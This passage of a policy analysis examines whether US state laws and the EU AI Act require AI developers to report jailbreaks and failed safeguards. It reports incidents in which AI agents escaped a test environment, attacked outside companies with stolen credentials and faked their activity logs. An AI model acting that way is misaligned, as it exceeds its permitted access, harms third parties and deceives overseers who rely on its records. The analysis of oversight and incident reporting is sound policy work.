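New York probably dropped the trigger for failed safeguards more to match California than because of any objection to the trigger itself. A developer that operates in both states would rather apply one definition than two. But New York did not have to adopt the narrower definition to make that possible, since a developer can satisfy both states by reporting everything the broader one covers.

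The replacement's findings fit the older definition better than the new one. The stated purpose of prompt reports is to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A working jailbreak that unlocks advice on nerve agents is an emerging risk, but the replacement does not make it reportable.

### The arguments for narrower reporting

According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The analysis's list of amendments does not link each change to an objection. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

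Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California who opposed SB 1047 wrote to Newsom in 2024, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". The committee quotes at length from Newsom's veto message, in which he objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems could do. The quoted passages do not criticise incident reporting.

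Bores told Mission Local that the veto was a mistake because governments plan for attacks on national security before they happen. Newsom's demand for evidence is also a reason to collect reports of failed safeguards, since those reports would provide some. The expert group he convened after the veto recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to build up this kind of evidence. Doubt about the scale of a danger is a reasonable ground for not banning a model, but it is a poor reason not to collect reports of near misses.

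Industry groups also warned about the burden on developers. *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a defense of New York's bill by the AI policy writer Mowshowitz, quotes Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, who called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Her description was wrong about the bill as passed, which applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

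Other critics argued, more convincingly, that a 72-hour deadline would distract a company from dealing with the incident. Mowshowitz replied that the report could be two sentences long and that 72 hours is a common standard for cybersecurity breaches. Writing the report would take little time, but deciding whether a jailbreak was reportable could take much longer, especially if lawyers had to judge whether a failure was "critical".

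An advantage of a harm trigger is that people can usually agree that somebody has died, whereas two careful engineers could disagree about whether a jailbreak is evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties. Wiener told the committee that SB 53 covered "carefully defined" incidents, but the enacted definition is not very precise either. Developers must still interpret "loss of control", "materially contribute" and "no meaningful human oversight", and they must do so after an attack, when they have the most reason to prefer a narrow reading.

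A broader rule might also produce too many reports. The Cal OES spokesperson who defended SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack made a similar point. The concern is reasonable, since researchers can find dozens of universal jailbreaks. If each counted as a separate incident, officials could spend their time reading about small variations on the same technique.

New York's 2025 wording would have excluded most trivial cases by requiring a critical failure and demonstrable evidence of greater risk, though it did not provide for grouping similar jailbreaks into one report. California's problem is too few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August 2026 hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. Legislators apparently knew that the state might receive no reports at first.

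Reports about failed safeguards could also put sensitive details into government files. Criminals could use a description of a jailbreak that still works, and New York's 2025 bill did not exempt incident reports from public records requests. SB 1047 exempted developers' safety protocols and audit reports from these requests, but the official summary at the start of the bill mentions no exemption for incident reports.

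The enacted laws' exemption for incident reports addresses most of this problem without a harm trigger, and the legislatures could have added it to the older definition. The 2025 bill also required only a "short and plain statement", so a developer could have reported that a filter had failed without explaining how to defeat it. Hackers could still steal confidential files, but that risk is a reason to keep technical details out of the reports.

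### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

In 2026, Wiener claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He had reasons to favor the bill, since he wrote it and was running for Congress, but its text mostly supports his claim, which depends on the bill's several triggers.

Two of the triggers fit the attack. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without being asked, which looks like a model autonomously doing something "other than at the request of a user". OpenAI could have argued that the models were only pursuing a task its testers had set, but the testers had not requested an attack on a real company. The attack also involved a failure of technical controls, since the models escaped from their test environment. With hundreds of agents involved, it would be hard to deny that the failure was critical.

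OpenAI would have had more room to dispute whether the attack "demonstrably increases" the risk of critical harm. The actual damage was far below $500 million, and the company could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without adding to it. But the danger grew during the attack, because the agents were using stolen credentials on another company's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. The conduct also matched the kind described in SB 1047's definition of critical harm, which included serious crimes by models acting with "limited human oversight".

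The bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and at least some of the models involved probably met both thresholds. Its reporting duty had no exception for incidents during testing. So Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the attack.

A report of the attack might not have added much, because OpenAI disclosed it publicly, but an earlier report could have been more valuable. If the irregular activity OpenAI detected in May had already shown that agents were escaping their controls, SB 1047 could have required the company to tell the Attorney General while there was still time to prevent the attack. Whether the bill would have required this depends on what OpenAI knew in May, which METR's investigation did not cover.

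SB 53's July 2025 draft would probably have covered the attack without SB 1047's more contentious requirements, such as annual audits and the ability to shut a model down. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, and the draft made such deception reportable without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The draft also covered a loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount of damage.

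## Do other existing rules require a jailbreak to be disclosed?

A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak before anyone gets hurt normally has no duty to tell the public, California or New York about it. The two state laws' duties besides incident reporting mostly concern what a developer plans and publishes before it releases a model. The European Union comes closer to requiring disclosure, because a developer that follows the EU's code of practice would probably have to tell the regulator about a jailbreak that undermined its case for releasing the model. The US federal arrangements are voluntary, so they do not by themselves create a legal duty to disclose.

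### The published framework

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover the developer's mitigations, how it reviews their adequacy before deployment, how it uses outsiders to assess them, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and what leads it to update the framework. New York's list is the same. Neither list includes telling anyone when a mitigation fails.

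A jailbreak found after release could still become public if it led the developer to change its framework. Both laws require the developer to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, a developer that had promised to filter requests about weapons would have to publish the change if it decided to rely on account bans instead. But a developer can repair a filter without changing its framework, and most jailbreaks would probably lead only to a repair.

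The developer must also comply with its own framework. If it promised there to tell Cal OES about every universal jailbreak, it would have to do so even if nobody had been harmed, though few companies are likely to make that promise.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under this part of SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

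OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project could make its case because it could compare OpenAI's public framework with the safety report published with the model. When a filter fails months after release, there may be no public report to compare with the framework. Outsiders would then have to find the jailbreak themselves before they could ask whether the developer had kept its promises.

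### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

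The duty arises at release, so a jailbreak found a month later need not appear in any report until the next release. Even then, the developer has to summarise only its assessments of the new model, which may not cover the old model's weaknesses.

Repairing the safeguard could require a new report if the repair substantially modified the model. A new filter probably would not, because it runs alongside the model without changing it. Training the model to refuse more requests changes it, but the developer could call the change minor, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. The developer may also redact details to protect public safety, which would be a good reason to leave out a jailbreak that still works.

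### A filter that turns out not to work

Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 February 2027 and states in its transparency report that its filters block requests for help with nerve agents. On 1 March its staff learn that a simple trick gets past the filters almost every time, though nobody has used it to hurt anyone.

Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. The statement about the filters was wrong and probably material, because the laws include expert help with a chemical weapon in their definitions of catastrophic risk. But they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer tested its filters properly before release, it did nothing unlawful in February.

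It is less clear whether the developer may leave the report on its website after 1 March. The Attorney General could argue that a company keeps making a statement for as long as the statement is published, so this one stopped being made in good faith when the staff learned the truth. The developer could reply that the law forbids making false statements but does not require anyone to correct old ones. The reply fits the wording slightly better, since the exception depends on how the statement "was made", but a prudent developer would still amend the page.

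The developer certainly may not repeat the claim. If a spokesman told a journalist in April that the filters block such requests, the company would be making a statement it knew to be false. The ban covers interviews and sales pages as well as the documents that the laws require.

The developer could delete the claim without explaining why. It could also say that its filters block most requests about nerve agents. That might still be true of users who don't know the jailbreak, but leaving out a known and easy way around the filters could itself be misleading. The ban therefore restricts what the developer can say about its filters but does not require the developer to disclose the jailbreak.

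### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A customer's jailbreak is not internal use, so it would not usually appear in these summaries. It might appear if the developer's own staff or AI agents relied on the same safeguard and the developer reassessed the internal risk after learning that the safeguard was weak.

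The duty covers only assessments that the developer chooses to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law sets no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip assessments or make them less rigorous. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn this way. California's law lets officials pass on incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention these summaries. The New York State Senate bill expressly allows the DFS office to share the summaries with other government bodies.

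### Employees who report a jailbreak

An employee may be able to disclose a jailbreak even if the company would rather not. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger comes from their employer's activities and results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The protection also covers reports to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

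San Francisco Public Press reported that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe. The newspaper understated the exception, because the provision on what employees may disclose covers dangers and does not require that anyone has been hurt. The newspaper took the harm requirement from the definition of a critical safety incident, but the law uses that term in a separate provision to identify which employees it protects, who are those working on the risk of such incidents.

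An engineer who tests filters and finds that one no longer stops requests about nerve agents could therefore probably report it to the Attorney General the same day. A jailbreak that helps swindlers would not qualify, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to meet that standard. She overstated the difficulty, since reasonable cause requires much less than proof, but an employee might still hesitate to risk a career on it.

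The whistleblower provisions refer to "foundation models" rather than frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a dangerous jailbreak of one of its smaller models, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving that model.

These provisions don't protect contractors, freelancers, board members or employees in unrelated jobs. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a legal violation, but a developer usually doesn't break the law by keeping quiet about a harmless jailbreak. New York relies on its existing law, which the newspaper says protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to the public.

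None of this requires employees to report anything. The public would learn little from any reports they made, because California exempts those reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of them.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act has a reporting duty that covers more models and much smaller harms than SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. It applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice explained below, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American laws.

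Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a copy of the relevant provision, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. An incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

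- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters a great deal for jailbreaks because the model harms the victim only through the person who misuses it. Without that word, a developer might argue that this person caused the harm and the model did not.

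The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, so it can apply even if a developer argues that a jailbroken model has not malfunctioned because it only did what its user asked. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and use by a criminal falls within that phrase.

### Deadlines and contents

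The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

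A developer that has signed the Code must send a first report within these periods, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

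Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it isn't sure that the model caused the harm, as long as it suspects this is reasonably likely. It must also look for incidents, including in police and media reports. Neither state law directly requires such a search.

The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs used and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". A jailbreak is such a circumvention, and the wording is also good evidence that the drafters expected reports about misuse.

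The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says the Commission does not regard filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

### Two misuse cases under the EU rules

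If the invented gas attack, in which a man used a jailbroken model's advice and injured 12 people, had happened in a railway station in Lyon, probably neither California nor New York would require a report. The EU rules require one if even one person's health is seriously harmed, so the developer would probably have nothing to report if all 12 victims had only sore eyes. If at least one injury was serious and the police told the developer on 22 March that its model was involved, the first report would be due by 6 April, or by 1 April if a victim had died.

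In the data extortion described earlier, criminals used Claude to steal payment card and identity records. If the victims were European and the model was above the EU's threshold, the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks seems to apply. But the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail, and the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. The theft must therefore also fit one of the harms on that list for the deadline to apply.

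It probably does, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and posting so many people's records on a public website very likely breaches the rules that protect it. The developer would not have to work out whether the losses passed $1 billion or how closely the criminals had supervised the model.

In the EU, a developer might have to report even a fraud in which someone used a jailbroken model to take a few million dollars, if the victims' losses amount to serious harm to property. The EU AI Act's definition gives no figure for such harm. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on reporting serious incidents covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, but not the separate duty for general-purpose models, so developers have little official help with borderline cases.

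### A jailbreak that has harmed nobody

A jailbreak without a victim is not a serious incident in the EU either, but the AI Office may still learn of it through another of the Code's requirements. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a "Model Report" justifying its claim that the model's risks are acceptable. The report must describe the model's safeguards, which under the Code should withstand jailbreaking, and their limitations. If the signatory later has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined", it must update the report.

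One example the Code gives of such grounds is a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the developer bans a man who is planning a gas attack, that easily fits the definition. If a researcher finds the same jailbreak and reports it, that fits less well, because the researcher was never going to hurt anyone. The discovery could still require an update, because the Code's examples also include any development suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

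The developer whose nerve-agent filters failed on 1 March would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office if it had signed the Code and its justification for release depended on those filters. If it had assumed from the start that determined users would get past the filters, and had also relied on account monitoring, it could argue that its justification was still valid.

The Code allows developers "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and then five business days to give the AI Office access. The AI Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security laws require, but the public sees at most a summary. A developer that has not signed the Code has made none of these commitments.

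Outside researchers get some help publishing their findings. A signatory must give some independent evaluators free access to its models, and may not take legal action against those evaluators over their findings if they follow certain rules. It can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk.

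### Enforcement in the EU as of December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

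The Commission's first known inquiries into particular incidents concern AI agents that attacked outside organisations, rather than jailbreaks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was assessing their answers and could open formal investigations that month. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer for failing to report an incident.

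OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES considered too minor for SB 53. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. That doubt matters less for jailbreaks, because most involve models already on the market.

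The AI Office may still struggle to discover a jailbreak that a developer doesn't disclose. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### US federal arrangements

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Government testers could find jailbreaks during that period, but they would not learn about jailbreaks found after release through early access alone.

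Participants may have agreed to more than that, but the framework's full terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a provision for developers to report safeguard failures. Developers also have reasons both for and against reporting these failures voluntarily. Officials might help fix a dangerous weakness, but they might also take the model off the market, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June showed.

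Leading AI companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord does not appear to require them to report failed safeguards, and a voluntary commitment would not by itself create a legal duty to report them.

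## Can incident reports show how well safeguards work in use?

The incident reports that California and New York require will show very little about how well safeguards work. Developers will probably file few or none in most years. A report need not identify the safeguard that failed, and nobody has to count the attempts that safeguards stopped. A report about a mass poisoning could help the police or persuade a legislature to act, but it would not show whether safeguards were generally getting better or worse.

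### The case for a feedback loop

California's legislators hoped to learn more than that. SB 53's findings (AGORA copy) state that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". This idea draws heavily on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

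The experts argued for "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for collecting accounts of harm and other unexpected problems once a product is in use. Regulators who do this don't have to predict every danger. They can also spot weaknesses that several companies' systems share, so that the companies can design better systems. Reporting places a fairly small burden on companies, because they have to write a report only when something goes wrong.

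For safeguards, developers report failures, officials look for patterns, developers fix the weaknesses, and later reports show whether the fixes worked. Jailbreaks seem well suited to this process because other developers can learn from one developer's failure. A jailbreak written for one model often works on others, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out.

Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, though without a jailbreak or a legal duty to report. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described the search to California legislators on 10 August, at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly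 Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Guru also described a smaller feedback loop inside Anthropic, in which her team investigates misuse and uses what it learns to decide what the safeguards should block. Safeguards can improve this way without a state's help, so reports to the government are mainly useful if they add something the company cannot provide, such as a comparison with other developers or a check on the company's own account.

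### What the loop needs, and what the laws provide

| What the loop needs | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody detects the failure | No direct duty to look | No direct duty to look |
| The report names the failed safeguard | Not required | Not required, though the DFS office could probably ask for it |
| A count of attempts to compare with the failures | Not required | Not required |
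| Somebody able to analyse the reports | Cal OES must review them | The DFS office must review them |
| A route back to developers | Only an annual summary | Only an annual summary |

Detecting incidents may be the hardest part. Thomas McClellan of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks told the same hearing that it would be very difficult to identify which attacks people had launched through a frontier model. A hacked company can see that somebody got in, but it usually can't see what helped them write the code. Incidents that developers do detect may fall outside the laws. Guru told legislators that one of the models involved in Anthropic's own incidents was not a frontier model.

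Both states require officials to review developers' reports, but learning from the reports is harder. Someone has to judge, for example, whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness or merely look alike. In August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said his agency was still establishing its procedures for AI incidents. Cost is unlikely to be the main problem while there are so few reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost a federal agency billions of dollars over ten years, but that agency would receive far more reports.

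Developers also get little information back from the reports. Neither law provides for officials to pass reports to AI companies, although the experts had suggested that agencies might share anonymised findings with them. A developer could read the annual summary, but it must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's cybersecurity. That probably excludes any useful description of a jailbreak that still works.

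California's legislators could fairly reply that they followed the experts' advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because some reporting systems elsewhere had collected so many reports that the useful ones were hard to find. But it also recommended reviewing the reports frequently and revising the criteria in response. The annual review of SB 53's definitions does not cover "critical safety incident". New York comes closer to following this second recommendation, since its annual report must include any updates to the law that the DFS office recommends.

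### Has anyone filed a report?

Cal OES does not appear to have disclosed how many reports it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had arrived through the state's portal. According to CalMatters, he replied that his agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold. He did not give a number, and there is none on the portal's public page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

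His answer suggests, but doesn't establish, that there had been no reports. He may have been cautious because the reports are confidential. SB 53's reporting section doesn't appear to stop Cal OES from publishing only the number of reports, which would not reveal who filed them or why.

The first official figures should come in the states' annual summaries, starting with California's in 2027. Keeping the summaries anonymous will be difficult if they cover only one or two incidents. If one mentioned a chemical attack that injured more than 50 people, readers would recognize the attack, and journalists would probably find out which company's model had helped. Officials may have to either describe such an incident too vaguely for others to learn from it or effectively name the developer.

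Legislators also made other information confidential while drafting SB 53. The July 2025 version would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to the California Legislature's list of later amendments, developers would instead send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. But voluntary disclosures leave out whatever a company chooses not to share. KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models still in development had gone rogue at companies that did not disclose it. The same is true of jailbreaks. If a company has reported nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards held, it failed to notice the misuse, the harm was too small to require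 a report, or it broke the law by not reporting.

### What would a year without reports show?

If Cal OES's first summary lists no incidents, that would be only weak evidence that safeguards are working well, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation uses illustrative figures because nobody knows the real ones.

If qualifying incidents happen independently, at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of a year with none is e^−λ. When λ is 3, that probability is about 0.05, or one year in twenty. A year without incidents is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about three a year.

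A misuse is successful when somebody gets past the safeguards and uses the model's help to do harm. Suppose one successful misuse in 10,000 does enough harm to qualify. Three qualifying incidents would correspond to 30,000 successful misuses. A year with no reports would be compatible with either 30,000 successful misuses or none.

The calculation also assumes that developers discover and report every qualifying incident. If they reported only half, the upper limit would double, to six incidents and 60,000 successful misuses. The limit would fall slowly with more years without a report. After ten such years, it would be 0.3 incidents a year, which still corresponds to 3,000 successful misuses annually.

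Three chemical attacks with more than 50 casualties each would be all over the news, so the lack of such news is good evidence that the real rate was lower. It is weaker evidence for a cyberattack whose losses are spread over many companies. Where the lack of news is reassuring, the absence of incident reports adds almost nothing. We would also learn little from the news about the thousands of smaller harms.

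### How long would it take to notice safeguards getting worse?

Suppose instead that there are 100 successful misuses a year, and that one in 10,000 still does enough harm to qualify. Developers would file an average of 0.01 reports a year, or one a century. If they had to report every successful misuse, they would file 100 a year. Now suppose the safeguards get worse and the number of successful misuses doubles.

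| | Developers report only qualifying harm | Developers report every successful misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports a year before the change | 0.01 | 100 |
| Expected reports a year after the change | 0.02 | 200 |
| Time needed to notice | About 1,000 years | About five weeks |

Each of these times is how long ten reports would normally take to arrive. If the rate had not changed, there would be a slightly less than 5 per cent chance of 16 or more reports in that period, so officials could reasonably treat 16 as a sign that the rate had risen. If the rate had doubled, they would expect 20 reports and would have about an 84 per cent chance of receiving at least 16. Ten reports would normally take about five weeks to arrive at a rate of 100 a year, and 1,000 years at a rate of 0.01 a year. Even if the lower rate doubled, the average wait for a single report would be 50 years.

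When somebody publishes a jailbreak, many people may use it in the same week, so the number of reports would vary more than this calculation assumes. Officials might need several months to be confident that safeguards had really got worse, but that would often still be soon enough to act.

More failures also don't necessarily mean worse safeguards. If 1,000 people try to misuse a model and 100 succeed, the safeguards have failed 10 per cent of the time. If 4,000 try the next year and 200 succeed, the failure rate has fallen to 5 per cent, although twice as many people have succeeded. The public might reasonably care more about the 200 successes, but an engineer checking whether a new filter worked would also need to know the number of attempts.

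Attempts are hard to count. If a user rephrases the same question fifty times before getting an answer, that could be one attempt or fifty. A developer also can't easily tell someone planning a poisoning from a novelist or a curious teenager. Unless two companies agreed on what to count, they could honestly report very different failure rates for equally good safeguards.

### What can other industries teach?

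Aviation has perhaps the most admired system for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has received more than two million reports since 1976. People use it partly because NASA removes their names and the FAA offers limited protection from penalties. They also usually want the same thing as the FAA, such as a change to a confusing sign that nearly sent a pilot onto the wrong runway.

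The reports are very useful for understanding how mistakes happen. But even two million of them do not provide a failure rate, and NASA warns that they cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

The comparison with jailbreaks is also imperfect. A pilot generally knows about his own near miss, but a developer may never notice that somebody got past its filters, and the person who did so has good reason not to report it. The nearest equivalent to the pilot is a researcher who finds a jailbreak and wants it fixed. Criminals may also read a published account of a jailbreak and adapt it, whereas a hazard such as a confusing sign does not change in response to safety advice.

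Incident reports can miss most problems, as they once did for medical devices. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The rule also covers some near misses, because manufacturers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. But in 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so that figure is a poor guide to current reporting.

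A legal duty to report does not ensure that incidents get reported. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Jailbreaks are probably even easier to miss than medical incidents, where a doctor can see the patient and inspect the faulty device.

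A rise in reported incidents can be hard to interpret. Dixon and Frase note that reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, rose significantly between 2019 and 2023 and passed 736. Autopilot might have become more dangerous, but there were also more Teslas on the road. In 2021 the US road safety regulator also began requiring companies to report certain crashes, which would have increased the number reported even if Autopilot had not become more dangerous.

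The crash reports are still more useful than jailbreak reports would be under the state laws. The regulator publishes much of the data, and a crash leaves a damaged car and often a recording from its sensors. Researchers can also compare the crashes with the distance driven where they know it. Chatbots have no equally obvious measure of exposure, since a million conversations about cooking don't test a chatbot's safeguards against chemical weapons.

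Incident counts are also comparable only if they define an incident the same way. Dixon and Frase examined two public databases of AI incidents that relied mainly on media reports. One had 547 incidents in September 2023, while the other had more than 1,100 entries by July of that year, partly because it included controversies as well as incidents.

A single, properly investigated incident can teach a great deal, even without statistics. Dixon and Frase credit transport investigation boards with finding the root causes of accidents, which regulators then use to improve safety. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates such a board for AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. An independent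 board with legal powers could have insisted on examining this.

### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage reporting?

A developer's record of how its safeguards failed may become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave researchers' reports of jailbreaks unanswered. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though OpenAI later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that liability matters to OpenAI, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak because of it.

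In the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's complaint cites OpenAI's own account of how late it discovered the attack as proof of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to explain less.

But according to Xinhua, the complaint is also about the many losses of control that OpenAI had not disclosed publicly. A company that hides its failures may therefore have to defend both the failures and hiding them.

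The two state laws offer developers only limited protection. Both exempt reports from public records requests, so journalists and competitors can't get them that way, but the reporting sections give no immunity from lawsuits. New York's DFS office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. Victims who sue a developer may also be able to get its internal records through the court.

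The fear of lawsuits probably matters least for the incidents that developers must report now. If a jailbroken model helped somebody injure 60 people, the victims would probably sue whether or not the developer had filed a report, and a few plain sentences to Cal OES would add little to their case. The fear matters more for a near miss, because the report might be the only record outside the company. Unfortunately, reports of near misses would also reveal the most about safeguards.

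There is therefore a good case for giving developers some protection when they report near misses, as aviation does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, which shield people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. But too much protection would make it harder for victims to get compensation, and lawsuits sometimes uncover what regulators missed. The report gives the example of cigarette companies, which hid their research on the harms of smoking for decades until litigation helped bring it out.

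A duty that applied to every developer would also make honesty less of a disadvantage, since competitors would have to report their failures too. At least one developer seems willing to accept broader duties. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The article also mentions a more cynical explanation, that the request let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking. The request concerned what models do during development, and OpenAI might feel differently about reporting its customers' jailbreaks.

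### What do threat reports and outside tests already reveal?

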